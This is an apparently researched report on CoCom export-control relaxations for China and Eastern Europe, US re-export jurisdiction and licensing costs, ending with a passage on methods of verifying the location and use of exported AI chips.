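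### How CoCom relaxed controls for one country

CoCom could remove an item from its lists for all buyers, or keep it listed and change the procedure for a particular buyer. By the mid-1980s many entries on the industrial list covered several levels of performance, and the level determined how much say the other members had over an export. The National Academies described five procedures, shown here from strictest to loosest.

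| Procedure | What the exporting government had to do |
| --- | --- |
| General exception | Get the agreement of every other member |
| Favourable consideration | Submit each case, which members would treat kindly if it met stated conditions |
| One-time review | Wait up to 45 days for a decision on a type of product, after which later sales faced lighter rules or none |
| Notification | Tell CoCom 30 days before shipment |
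| Administrative exception | Decide for itself and send CoCom monthly statistics |

Suppose a West German firm wants to sell a computer to a bank in Shanghai, and the machine is slightly too fast for an administrative exception. The West German government has to take the case to CoCom in Paris, where any member can block it. If CoCom then raises the limit for China above the machine's speed, the West German government can approve the sale alone. The firm still needs a national licence, and selling the same computer to a buyer in Moscow still requires full review.

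### China's Green Line

The United States began to favour China over the Soviet Union in 1981, according to the House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*, part of the Cox Report. In 1983 it moved China into a more favourable licensing group (Nimmo 1984, *United States Policy Regarding Technology Transfer to the People's Republic of China*), then proposed a similar change to its allies. At the end of 1985 CoCom agreed that members could sell China equipment in 27 categories without asking CoCom first, up to technical limits that officials called the China Green Line.

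By May 1990 the Green Line for computers was a processing data rate of 550 million bits per second, about the speed of a large IBM 3081 mainframe. The general limit that Nixon approved in 1974 had been 32 million.

Many sales still needed CoCom's approval. The committee received about 1,500 requests for exceptions a year in 1988 and 1989, compared with 1,087 in 1977. Nearly half came from the United States, and many of those were for China. This was probably partly because members had stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, so exporters had more to gain by applying for China. Less advanced goods still went to Soviet buyers under national licences. McLaughlin (1990) reports in *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a Heritage Foundation paper, that the Commerce Department reviewed some 1,800 applications for the Soviet Union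 in a year and granted 1,251.

China allowed very little verification in return for easier licensing. Under American rules, some applications needed a Chinese end-user certificate, but nobody could check it on site.

### Safeguards for Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

Communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in late 1989, and on 2 May 1990 President George H. W. Bush proposed a general relaxation of export controls. His press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), announced that the United States wanted to drop 30 of the industrial list's 120 categories and replace the rest with a much shorter "core list" by the end of the year. Any destination would be able to buy computers up to 275 million bits per second freely, and civilian buyers would get favourable treatment up to the Green Line. Other proscribed countries would therefore get computers on terms close to China's without giving anything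 in return.

The proposal went further for Eastern Europe, offering modern fibre-optic equipment and some microwave communications systems if the buyer's country adopted safeguards against diversion. Fitzwater gave two examples of such safeguards, "identification of authorized uses and verification inspections". A country whose safeguards CoCom had approved would be treated as moving towards removal from the proscribed list.

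CoCom agreed to most of this in June. It offered special treatment in limited areas to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and promised broad special treatment later to any country that posed a lesser threat and protected the technology it imported. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls* (Raanan, 1991), the three governments had to develop control systems that would prevent diversion to proscribed countries, and to cut their intelligence contacts with those countries. McLaughlin, also writing at the time, adds that they had to ensure that buyers used the goods only for civilian purposes.

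The condition about intelligence contacts was unusual because inspectors could not check it by looking at equipment. A French official had told a National Academies delegation that the Soviet networks in all three countries were still in place, so some former operatives were presumably still at work. A Polish factory might keep its Western machine where the licence required while an engineer sent the manuals to Moscow. Western governments could judge that risk only from their own intelligence and their opinion of the new leaders in Warsaw, Budapest and Prague.

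Fitzwater did not say who would carry out the inspections. The safeguards seem to have relied mainly on the importing governments. The United States helped Hungary design and implement its system, and by 1994 American exporters had to support licence applications with import certificates from the Hungarian, Polish, Czech or Slovak authorities. Local officials therefore probably did most of the routine checking, as Danish or Swiss officials did under IC/DV. It is unclear how often Western officials visited the buyers.

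Countries with the new status became eligible for somewhat more powerful computers. Tech Monitor reported that exporters could now request licences for computers of up to 1,000 million bits per second, and that Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia would get favourable consideration up to 2,000 million. Even the lower figure was above the 723.5 million of the Cyber 76, which Washington had refused to Moscow's weather centre in 1977. The limit rose more because of thirteen years of progress in computing than because of any safeguard Control Data could offer.

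The French official said that American intelligence agencies objected to installing fibre-optic cable in the Soviet Union because they would lose signals they could otherwise intercept. He understood the concern but thought it had nothing to do with CoCom, whose purpose was not to help with eavesdropping. End-use checks could not have resolved this objection, because the agencies would lose those signals even if the cable carried only ordinary telephone calls.

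### The British objection

Days before Bush's announcement, British officials told the same delegation why they opposed giving Eastern Europe better terms than the Soviet Union. They wanted a single short core list for all destinations. If Hungary could buy goods that the Soviet Union could not, they argued, Soviet agents would try harder to get them through Hungary. The Foreign Office representative thought East European guarantees against diversion were suspect at best and more likely worthless.

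They did not think verification could make up for the weak guarantees. Effective checks would have to ensure that each item went to its proper user and continue for as long as the equipment lasted. The British government did not believe this was worth the cost or that anyone would pay for it. It also expected any end-use scheme to extend American jurisdiction abroad, which it already found unacceptable.

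The British argument about duration has merit. A telephone exchange might work for twenty years, so a buyer who intended to divert it could wait until five years of visits ended. But checks need to last only as long as the equipment is worth diverting, which for computers was a much shorter time. In 1990 Bush proposed free sale of computers far more powerful than a machine just above the 1974 limit. The argument is stronger for machine tools. Toshiba's propeller cutters would have been valuable to the Soviet navy for many years, and visits would have had to continue for about as long.

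Those who objected to the cost assumed that exporting governments would do the checking. CoCom adopted a scheme that left much of the checking to the importing governments. This made the scheme cheaper, but it depended on the guarantees that the British distrusted.

British policy was also inconsistent, as the officials partly admitted, because Britain already applied looser rules to China than to the Warsaw Pact. They said they would have to review this once the core list was complete. A group of British electronics and telecommunications companies told the delegation that Eastern Europe was no more threatening than China, and had asked their government to give the Soviet Union and its allies the same terms as China.

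CoCom decided by consensus, so Britain must have accepted the special treatment in June. According to Hansard (1991), the Foreign Office minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament the following March that the members had extended the safeguards procedure to Poland, and that Hungary and Czechoslovakia already had it. By 1992 Britain favoured modest procedural changes, then further relaxation and perhaps removal from the list. The later steps would depend on effective export controls and progress in democracy and arms control, according to a summary of a British file in NonPro Archive's *Page 156 from FCO 177-654* (2023).

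Britain probably changed its mind because the new governments had become more credible. There is no sign that inspection methods had improved. In February 1991 the members of the Warsaw Pact agreed to dismantle its military structure. A Hungarian promise to keep Western computers from the Soviet Union was much easier to accept once Hungary was leaving the Soviet alliance.

### What each country had gained by 1994

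In December 1991 CoCom adopted criteria for taking countries off the proscribed list. In June 1992 it agreed to set up a Cooperation Forum, where members and the reforming countries discussed export control standards and technical help. The forum first met that November. Hansard (1992) shows that 24 destinations were still proscribed in December 1992, including Poland, Czechoslovakia, Russia and China.

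| Country | Easier terms | Removal from the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| East Germany | Temporary, shorter control list from mid-1990 | 3 October 1990, on unification with West Germany |
| Hungary | Safeguards procedure before March 1991 | 1 May 1992 |
| Czechoslovakia | Safeguards procedure before March 1991 | Both successor states in early 1994, shortly before CoCom closed |
| Poland | Safeguards procedure from February 1991 | After December 1992; American rules treated it as no longer proscribed by May 1994 |
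| China | Green Line from the end of 1985 | Still listed when CoCom closed |

Removal made a practical difference to how American firms could sell. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (1994), issued in May of that year, moved Poland and the Czech and Slovak Republics into the licensing group used for much of the non-communist world. Exporters could now use distribution licences there, along with a general licence that covered many controlled goods without an application. (The same rule abolished the Yugoslav end-use certificate, which had outlived the country that issued it, and accepted a signed statement from the buyer instead.)

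Two years after Hungary came off the list, the 1994 regulations still referred to Hungarian import certificates in support of licence applications. This was less of a burden than it sounds, since CoCom members used similar certificates among themselves.

### Politics or verification

Much of the relaxation was unrelated to safeguards. When CoCom agreed on the core list in May 1991, Fitzwater (1991) said it halved the existing controls, which members had already cut by a third the year before. If the two cuts are comparable, only about a third of the original controls remained. The core list removed controls on most of the computers the United States was then exporting, for Soviet as well as Hungarian buyers.

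In 1991, White House Press Secretary Fitzwater gave two reasons for treating Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia better than the rest: the disintegration of the Warsaw Pact and the three countries' agreements to prevent diversion. The 1992 *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Relaxation of Restrictions on Exports to Hungary* called Hungary's removal a tribute to its "democratic transition and its adoption of safeguards". Since the political changes and the safeguards came at about the same time, these three cases alone cannot show which mattered more.

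China is a better test because its political standing changed while verification there stayed the same. It gained the Green Line in 1985 without admitting inspectors, when Washington already favoured it over the Soviet Union. In June 1989, Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. The National Academies reported that the United States afterwards directed officials to deny, delay or closely review licences for China. CoCom's members also stopped granting China special relaxations of controls. The end use of Western goods there had not become harder to check, so politics must explain both the improvement and the halt.

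The halt did not fully reverse the earlier easing. China kept the Green Line and also benefited from most of the general relaxation after 1990. Its advantage over other communist and formerly communist countries shrank because the others caught up. In 1992 the United States proposed to eliminate the remaining advantage by giving the former Soviet republics better terms. A Foreign and Commonwealth Office briefing (1992) said that the proposal's motives were political, not strategic, and that the Americans would probably justify it by citing China's record on weapons proliferation. The briefing is not neutral evidence, since Britain had its own reason to want controls on China to loosen steadily. It wanted this because it expected other members to treat Hong Kong more and more as part of China as the 1997 handover approached. By May 1994, American rules set the same computer limits for China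 as for Russia and the other former Soviet republics.

The Green Line covered moderately sophisticated goods, for which CoCom's members may have thought inspections unnecessary, so China's case does not show that it could have bought a supercomputer on the same terms.

East Germany needed no separate safeguards system. It left the list on the day it joined West Germany because it had become part of a CoCom member (Hansard, 1990). Verification continued there, because the political decision to reunify immediately brought every firm in Leipzig and Dresden under West German export law.

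Import certificates and delivery verifications were not enough to get Romania and Bulgaria the treatment that Poland had received. The United States began accepting these documents from both countries in May 1994, and both later joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. But according to the House Select Committee, the United States still controlled exports to them on national security grounds at the end of the 1990s. Import certificates were only one part of a control system, and Washington may have doubted that the two governments enforced the rest.

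Safeguards most clearly affected when countries left the list. Hungary and Czechoslovakia broke with communism within weeks of each other and received the safeguards procedure at about the same stage. Hungary, whose control system the Americans had helped to build, left the list nearly two years before the Czech and Slovak Republics, which left after passing laws on re-exports. Czechoslovakia's division in January 1993 probably caused part of the delay, since two new states had to set up their own controls. Still, the order is what one would expect if political change made removal possible and working controls determined when it happened.

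The Czechs and Slovaks gained less from their later removal from CoCom's list, because CoCom had freed so many goods in the meantime. Tech Monitor quoted Rodney Hough of the American embassy in the Czech Republic, who did not expect removal to make much difference to the economy, though it might free some firms from bureaucracy. Eduard Mika, who ran the computer company APP Group, welcomed the political signal but said the only big benefit for his firm would be less paperwork.

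## Re-export rules, sovereignty disputes and lost sales

When the Czech Republic left CoCom's list in 1994, one local computer firm expected little benefit beyond less paperwork. Companies in West Germany, France and Switzerland, which CoCom had never embargoed, had complained about American paperwork for decades. They objected more to American jurisdiction than to inspectors. The United States claimed authority over American goods, and over foreign products containing American parts, long after the goods had left the country.

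### Permission from two governments

According to the National Academies, American law in the 1980s covered goods abroad if they came from the United States, contained or relied on American goods or technology, or had an exporter that was American or under American control. A foreign company reselling such goods generally needed approval from the US Commerce Department if an American firm would have needed a licence to ship them directly to the same customer. The foreign company usually needed a licence from its own government as well.

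Whether a foreign product containing American parts needed a US re-export licence depended on the parts' share of its value. In 1990 the threshold was 25 percent. Suppose a West German firm sells a $100,000 measuring machine to a customer in Brazil. The machine contains $30,000 worth of American electronics that would need a licence if their maker sent them to Brazil directly. Because the electronics make up 30 percent of the machine's value, the firm needs a US licence to ship it.

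| Design | Controlled American parts | Share of the price | Whose permission the firm needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | $30,000 | 30% | West Germany's and Washington's |
| One $6,000 American board replaced by a Japanese one | $24,000 | 24% | West Germany's |
| Complete American machine, resold | $100,000 | 100% | West Germany's and Washington's |

Replacing a single board frees the firm from American control, even though the machine does the same work. In 1986 the Commerce Department proposed a threshold of 20 percent for sales to most non-communist countries, which would have required the firm to replace $10,000 worth of parts. Both thresholds are based on price, which is a poor guide to military importance. A $20,000 processor that does all the sensitive work falls below the threshold, while $30,000 worth of ordinary controlled boards exceeds it.

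American export controls covered some products that contained no American parts. A Swiss company that built a controlled machine from American technical data could need Washington's approval to sell it to the Soviet bloc. The National Academies thought this rule mainly affected industrial countries outside CoCom, such as Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Singapore, because CoCom members already controlled such exports themselves.

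The National Academies reported in 1991 that no other CoCom member required this kind of permission. When a West German machine reached a cooperating country, Bonn expected that country's own export controls to deal with any resale. Washington could punish violations of its rules without going through a foreign court. The Commerce Department could publicly bar a company from buying American goods, and anyone who then supplied it with them risked the same penalty.

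### The international policeman

European governments put up with American enforcement of re-export rules in the early 1950s, when many advanced products came only from the United States and their countries depended on American aid and protection. But they resented it even then. In a 1955 study, the CFEP Drafting Group reported complaints that American inquiries invaded other countries' sovereignty, and wrote that the United States had found itself "in the position of international policeman". American officials investigated diversions themselves, pressed other governments to act, paid for some preventive measures and punished foreign firms.

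By then the Commerce Department had brought about 200 cases against suspected violators, a third of them against foreigners, and had suspended the trading rights of more than 500 people and firms. Foreign governments were angriest when the Americans punished a firm that had broken no local law. Some also objected to penalties against banks, shipping companies and freight forwarders that had played only a minor part in a diversion.

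Other governments disputed the claim over parts, arguing that an American component became "nationalized" once a factory had processed it or built it into something else, so the United States had no right to object if the finished product went to the Eastern bloc. On that view, the measuring machine counted as German. The 25 percent threshold was a compromise between this position and the American one.

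The group doubted that the policing had damaged goodwill much, but a government that depends on American aid may not voice its complaints. Officials had already begun to change their methods. Under a programme for withholding American privileges from suspect foreign firms, they no longer prejudged whether a firm had broken its own country's law, and they now encouraged its government to investigate first. The group also noted that passing evidence to a friendly government privately would embarrass it less than publicising the gaps in its controls.

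### The Soviet gas pipeline

The worst dispute came in 1982, over a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. Several West European countries had signed contracts to help build it. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences.

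Washington then told British and French manufacturers not to deliver, while their own governments told them to honour their contracts. Manufacturers that delivered could lose their American supplies. Reagan lifted the ban in November 1982.

This refusal had a political purpose. Everyone knew where the equipment was going and what it was for, so no inspection report would have satisfied Washington. Yet the dispute shaped how Europeans saw later American requests, including those for inspections. It is part of the background to British officials' fear in 1990 that checks in Eastern Europe would extend American jurisdiction.

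The commercial damage is harder to establish. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that General Electric, whose European licensees made turbines, won back its customers in Western Europe, but that its Italian and West German licensees looked for other suppliers or decided to develop the equipment themselves. Caterpillar's share of the Soviet market fell from 85 percent in 1978 to roughly 15 percent by 1984. Most of the business went to the Japanese firm Komatsu, which sold while Caterpillar waited for licences. The pipeline ban can explain only part of that fall, because relations worsened over those six years and, for part of that time, the rising dollar made American machines expensive.

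*Business Costs and Business Policy for Export Controls* (1987) drew on interviews with business people and officials in Europe and the United States, and used the pipeline as its main case. It put the measurable costs to American business far above the government's estimates. Companies had reason to overstate the costs and the government to understate them, so the true figure may lie in between. In 1985 Congress restricted the president's power to use foreign policy controls to block exports already under contract, which removed one of the Europeans' main grievances.

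### Designing out American parts

A foreign manufacturer could avoid the re-export rules by buying its parts elsewhere. In 1987 a National Academies panel on export controls said it had "heard repeatedly" in Europe that companies were switching to non-American sources, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

In the spring of 1990, British electronics and telecommunications firms told a later National Academies panel that American re-export controls were "damned interference", and that many companies avoided working with American firms for fear of a change in policy. French industrialists told the panel that the rules had forced foreign firms to "design-out" American components. They complained of having to obey two sets of laws, one of them complicated and published only in English, and suspected that the United States used the rules to keep its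 own firms ahead.

German accounts differed. The director of the Federation of German Industries said that few German firms had deliberately avoided American components to escape the rules, but that they regarded American firms as unreliable suppliers because Washington's foreign policy controls were capricious. The electrical manufacturers' association said that some firms might want to remove American parts. It added that the 25 percent rule had reduced the problem without eliminating it, and that the regulations were hardest on small and medium-sized firms, which could not afford compliance staff.

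The German director's federation disliked the controls, so he had little reason to play down the problem, and his estimate deserves some weight. The accounts can also be reconciled. An engineer choosing between an American and a Japanese chip considers price, quality and delivery, and may also count the risk of an American embargo against the American chip. If that risk decides the choice, the American supplier loses a sale because of the rules, even though the buyer did not set out to avoid them.

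American parts also lost ground for other reasons. American business people in Taiwan told the same panel that local manufacturers preferred Taiwanese components even when they cost more, and otherwise tended to buy from Japan. The National Academies reported that Airbus was reducing the share of American parts in its planes, but did so in a general account of growing foreign competition and government support. Nobody seems to have counted how many products firms redesigned because of the re-export rules.

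Many foreign firms had the easier option of ignoring the re-export rules. The US government received 14,088 re-export applications in fiscal 1985, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. It approved 12,055, refused 164 and returned most of the rest without a decision. In *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes*, written for the 1987 panel, Merrill analysed a sample of early 1986 applications from six countries that the Commerce Department would not name. American companies and their affiliates accounted for about 90 percent of the sample by value.

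| Where the applications came from | From American firms and affiliates | From foreign-owned firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three CoCom members | 87–98% | 2–13% |
| Three outside countries with American control agreements | 18–67% | 33–82% |

Merrill concluded that independent firms in CoCom countries often ignored the re-export rules or did not know about them, since American companies sent well under half of their exports to their own affiliates. Most CoCom governments refused to help enforce the rules, but Switzerland and a few other countries required their firms to follow the rules of the country a good had come from. The figures suggest that the cooperating countries outside CoCom also did more of the paperwork, though countries that had made agreements with Washington may simply have had fewer American affiliates.

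### Waiting for a licence

The 1987 panel had unusual access to Commerce Department licensing files. Its consultants examined samples of applications from 1985 and 1986. They also surveyed 170 exporters through ten trade associations, as well as 107 holders of distribution licences.

The Commerce Department reported that it took an average of 27 days to decide an application for an individual licence. Merrill put the wait at 54 days, from when a firm sent its application to when it received an answer. About 5 percent of cases took the department more than 100 days. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, Japan's trade ministry usually answered applications for non-communist destinations within two or three days and told companies early in their negotiations whether approval was likely.

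The buyer's country made a large difference. The figures below, from Merrill, are the department's own averages in days for the first quarter of 1986. The second row covers the 15 non-communist countries whose applications the Defense Department also reviewed.

| Destination | All cases | Decided by Commerce alone | Sent to other agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoCom members | 14 | 13 | 31 |
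| The 15 countries | 36 | 24 | 57 |
| China | 64 | 18 | 156 |
| Soviet bloc | 75 | 29 | 132 |

The sensitivity of the goods made much less difference. In a sample from June 1986, the least sensitive goods took an average of 19 days to license for CoCom countries and 39 days for the 15. Members could sell these goods even to the Soviet Union without consulting CoCom, and officials refused or returned none of the applications in this category. Buyers in the 15 countries therefore waited about three weeks longer than buyers in CoCom countries for a licence they were almost certain to get. The extra wait may have deterred some dishonest buyers from applying, but it only delayed honest ones.

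The longest delay recorded in the panel's report was 910 days. In March 1983 an American company applied to sell a $450,000 spectrometer, which identifies chemicals by their behaviour in a magnetic field, to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument was not on the control list, but it contained microprocessors and disk drives that were, although factories in several countries made these parts by the million. Officials approved the sale without explaining their concern. Meanwhile, a German competitor sold several similar instruments in the Eastern bloc.

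Exporters still report this kind of loss. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026), more than a third of companies put their losses from delayed licences at tens of millions of dollars or more. At most 21 companies answered, and all of them would benefit from faster licensing, so the survey is better evidence that companies complain of losses than of how large those losses are.

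### Counting the lost sales

In the 1987 panel's survey of 170 exporters, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the previous year mainly because of export controls. About a quarter had customers in non-communist countries turn down deals for that reason, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a supplier outside the United States. These firms accounted for about 28 percent of America's foreign high-technology sales.

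The questionnaire answers should be read with caution, because the trade associations that distributed it wanted looser controls, and a customer that says it would prefer another supplier has not necessarily left. Most of the large companies interviewed kept no record of lost sales, according to the National Academies, and foreign customers often did not give American controls as their reason for buying elsewhere. The consultants did not survey foreign companies, apart from a few American-based affiliates.

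Laboratory instruments provided a better test, because the rules for them changed twice within a year. In April 1984 the Commerce Department announced that it was removing licence requirements from about half of the controlled categories of analytic instruments. Late that year, after CoCom had revised its rules on built-in microprocessors, the department reimposed the requirements on most of them. Merrill reports a regression on quarterly American exports of these instruments to CoCom countries other than Canada, from mid-1978 to the autumn of 1985. The regression controlled for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, and included one variable for the loosening and another for the tightening.

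By the third quarter of 1984, exports were about 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. A year later they were about 12 percent lower than they would have been without the new controls. The tightening seems to have reduced exports more than the loosening raised them.

The estimates are imprecise, however. Their t-statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error, were 1.33 and −1.82. Merrill called the effects statistically significant, but they are significant only under a lenient test that assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The conventional 95 percent intervals, roughly −4 to +18 percent for the loosening and −26 to +2 percent for the tightening, both include zero. With only 30 quarters of data and a few months under each new rule, the estimates could not have been much more precise using this method.

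Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, used these results to estimate the cost for the whole economy in 1985. The calculation had four steps:

1. Assume that individual licensing cost American firms 10 percent of their sales to CoCom countries other than Canada, roughly the middle of the two instrument estimates.
2. Adjust this rate for other non-communist countries, using consultants' impressions of how much the controls hurt trade there.
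3. Assume half the rate for exports under distribution and other bulk licences, and a tenth for related goods that needed no application.
4. Apply the rates to the value of trade of each kind.

Finan's total of $9.3 billion consisted of lost sales of $5.9 billion to non-communist countries and $1.4 billion to the communist bloc, plus $0.5 billion each for administration, refused licences, reduced research spending and lost profits.

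That total is shaky. It extends a result for one small industry to aircraft and computers, where American firms had different advantages. Much of the lost research spending and profit would have come out of the same lost sales, so adding them counts some money twice. Finan also left out several costs that would raise the total, including warehousing and small firms that never tried to export. The panel published the estimate but did not base its conclusions on it. Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary whose office oversaw export controls, denounced the report and its authors, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

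Lost sales also overstate the economic loss, because workers and factories that do not make one export usually make something else. The Congressional Research Service (2000) explained that the true cost is the lost gain from trade, which is normally a fraction of the lost sales. It cited estimates from $500 million to $14 billion, a range so wide that it suggests nobody knew the real figure.

### Verification, refusal and jurisdiction

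Only one of these sources comes close to measuring the cost of verification alone. In May 1985 the Commerce Department began requiring foreign dealers under distribution licenses to screen their customers, train staff and keep records that the license holder and American officials could inspect. A year later, the 107 license holders in Merrill's survey had lost or removed 1,175 of their 3,686 foreign dealers and customers, or 32 percent.

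Half of the departures for which firms gave reasons were unrelated to the new rules, because customers had stopped ordering or the goods no longer needed a licence. Another 40 percent resulted from the cost of compliance or a refusal to comply. Nearly all those who left were independent foreign firms, and most kept buying under other arrangements. The licence holders expected to lose only $78.6 million in sales over three years, which Merrill scaled up to about $450 million for all licence holders, or $150 million a year. That was less than 1 percent of the roughly $22 billion in goods that American firms exported under these licences in 1985. Complying with the rules cost the licence holders about $100 million a year more than that.

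Finan's components give rough figures for the other burdens.

| Burden | Nearest annual figure | Why it is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and record-keeping by foreign dealers | About $250 million, including lost sales | Firms answered within weeks of the rules taking full effect |
| Refusal | $0.5 billion in refused licences | Firms rarely applied for licences they expected to be refused |
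| Re-export jurisdiction | $0.6 billion in lost sales of goods that needed no application | Finan chose the rate by judgement, and it also reflects general distrust of American policy |
| Licensing as a whole, including delay | $5.3 billion in lost sales | Finan extrapolated it from laboratory instruments |

Inspections and audits appear to have accounted for a small part of the cost, and the licence requirement itself for a much larger part. These categories overlap. The processing averages include time that embassies spent on pre-licence checks, and customers who cited "American controls" as their reason for leaving may have meant delay, inspection or fear of another pipeline embargo. The re-export figure also omits foreign companies' sales of their own products containing American parts, on which the consultants had no data.

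All these figures measure losses to American sellers, not to foreign buyers. When a Swiss factory gave up waiting for an American machine and bought a Japanese one, it lost only the difference in value between the two. That difference could be trivial for a personal computer and large for a supercomputer, and none of the studies measured it. Sales figures also could not measure the resentment of Indian engineers who had a Cray in New Delhi and could not use it.

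## How the location and use of AI chips can be verified

The Cray in New Delhi stood in one building, where American officials could watch who used it. A single order for AI chips may now include tens of thousands of identical processors, and the people using them may live in another country. These chips are harder to track than a supercomputer because factories make them in huge numbers and one fits in a suitcase. They are easier to track than memory chips because each leading chip holds its own secret key, which can be used to verify its identity over a network, and because thousands of them working together need a large building with a great deal of electricity.

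The United States restricts exports of AI chips because developers need large numbers of them to train and run the most capable AI models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, lists better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things such models could support. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, but accepts that the controls leave Chinese companies with less computing power. Smugglers evidently still find the chips worth the risk. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026).

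*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes methods that governments or companies could put into practice within about a year. Some check where the chips are, while others check who has them or what they are for.

### Counting chips on site

The simplest method is to send an inspector to check the chips in person. The inspector needs a list of the serial numbers the licence covers, which a registry of AI chips could supply. Checking every chip in a large data centre would take weeks, but a random sample can be enough.

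Suppose a licence covers 10,000 chips and the owner has secretly sold 100 of them. If an inspector picks 300 of the licensed chips at random, the chance that all of them are there is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5 percent, so the inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Smaller diversions are much harder to detect with the same sample size.

| Chips missing out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find a gap | Random checks needed for a 95% chance |
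| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | About 30 |
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |

The sample size needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing, not on the size of the site. If 1 percent of the chips were missing from a data centre with 100,000, checking 300 at random would detect at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

These odds hold only if the inspector picks chips individually from the whole site. A thief would probably take whole servers, so checking every chip in a few servers is less likely to reveal a theft. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 38 servers contain 304 chips, but if 12 of the site's 1,250 servers are gone, a random choice of 38 includes a missing one only about 31 percent of the time. The inspector would be much more likely to detect the theft by checking one chip in each of 300 servers.

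An owner who knows the date of an inspection can borrow chips to fill gaps or move chips that should not be there. Rehman (2026) therefore argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections must be random or come at very short notice. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors work on the same principle. Buyers have resisted this demand more than any other. India objected to surprise inspections of its Cray, and China never agreed to them for its computers.

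Avellar considers inspections effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would reserve them for risky exports. BIS could hardly inspect routinely, since its officers abroad already make nearly three checks a week each. As with earlier computers, inspectors also learn little from a visit about how the chips are used or what happens to them later.

A cheaper version is a video inspection, in which an auditor watches live and tells someone on site where to point the camera. The auditor might ask to see the serial number on a particular server, so the owner can't simply play a prepared recording. But the owner still controls the camera. Avellar warns that an owner could stage the scene or use AI to generate a false video feed, and that danger grows as video models improve. A video inspection is probably good enough to find a company that has no data centre, which has been a common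 reason for failed checks, but it is a poor way to catch a well-prepared cheat.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip connected to a network can help show where it is. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

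Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time between a server and a chip allows for up to about 100 km of distance. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and the equipment takes time to respond.

The owner can make a chip look farther away by slowing its answers, but cannot make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence, while a slow one proves little. (Radio signals cover about 300 km per millisecond, so someone who built a special radio link could answer in 10 milliseconds from 1,500 km away. A cautious verifier would use the larger figure.)

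Suppose a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, which places the chip within 1,000 km. The island of Hainan in southern China is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in mainland China. But the 1,000 km circle also includes Malaysia's capital and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. If the owner moved the chip across the bridge to Malaysia without permission, the measurement would hardly change. Near a border, the method needs much faster replies. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a server there would have to receive the reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out a chip on the Chinese side.

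Avellar thinks the cost would be relatively low, because the chips can already sign such messages. The main gap is the period before anyone installs them. A chip sends no answers while it sits in a crate or warehouse, or while a smuggler keeps it off the network. Chips can also stop answering for legitimate reasons. If one chip in 200 is out of service on a given day, a fleet of 100,000 will have 500 silent chips, and nobody can investigate all of them. Avellar therefore suggests using signal delay as a first test and sending an inspector, or arranging a video call, when something looks wrong. The method also assumes that a chip's key stays inside the chip, since anyone who copied the key could answer in its place.

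Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now uses a version of this method. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software combines signal delay with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 processors. That is a modest number, given that one British company, Nscale, has planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 Nvidia chips.

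### Checking the buyer and its business

Other checks begin before the sale. Exporters already have to know their customers, and Avellar recommends specialised software that searches company filings and other public records for hidden links to organisations on the Entity List. For example, if a new company in Kuala Lumpur orders 2,000 chips, its filings might show that it belongs to a holding company whose director also runs a Chinese firm on the list.

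Checking public ownership records works well as a screen, but Avellar notes that it cannot monitor the buyer afterwards. A company can change owners the week after delivery. The records also contain only what someone has filed, so the check is weakest in countries where owners can register through a stand-in.

The exporter can also compare the buyer's stated use for the chips with its known business. A property company that orders thousands of chips for "drug discovery" should have to explain the order. American officials made a similar check when they asked whether Yugoslavia's economy could use all the borax that its traders had ordered. This check catches implausible stories, but a buyer with a genuine business in the right field, such as the aircraft designer Embraer, passes easily.

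Checking a buyer's declared use against records is least informative for cloud companies, which rent out computing power to others. The exporter can confirm from the records that renting out chips is the company's business, as declared, but still doesn't know who the customers will be.

### Use, and computing power rented from abroad

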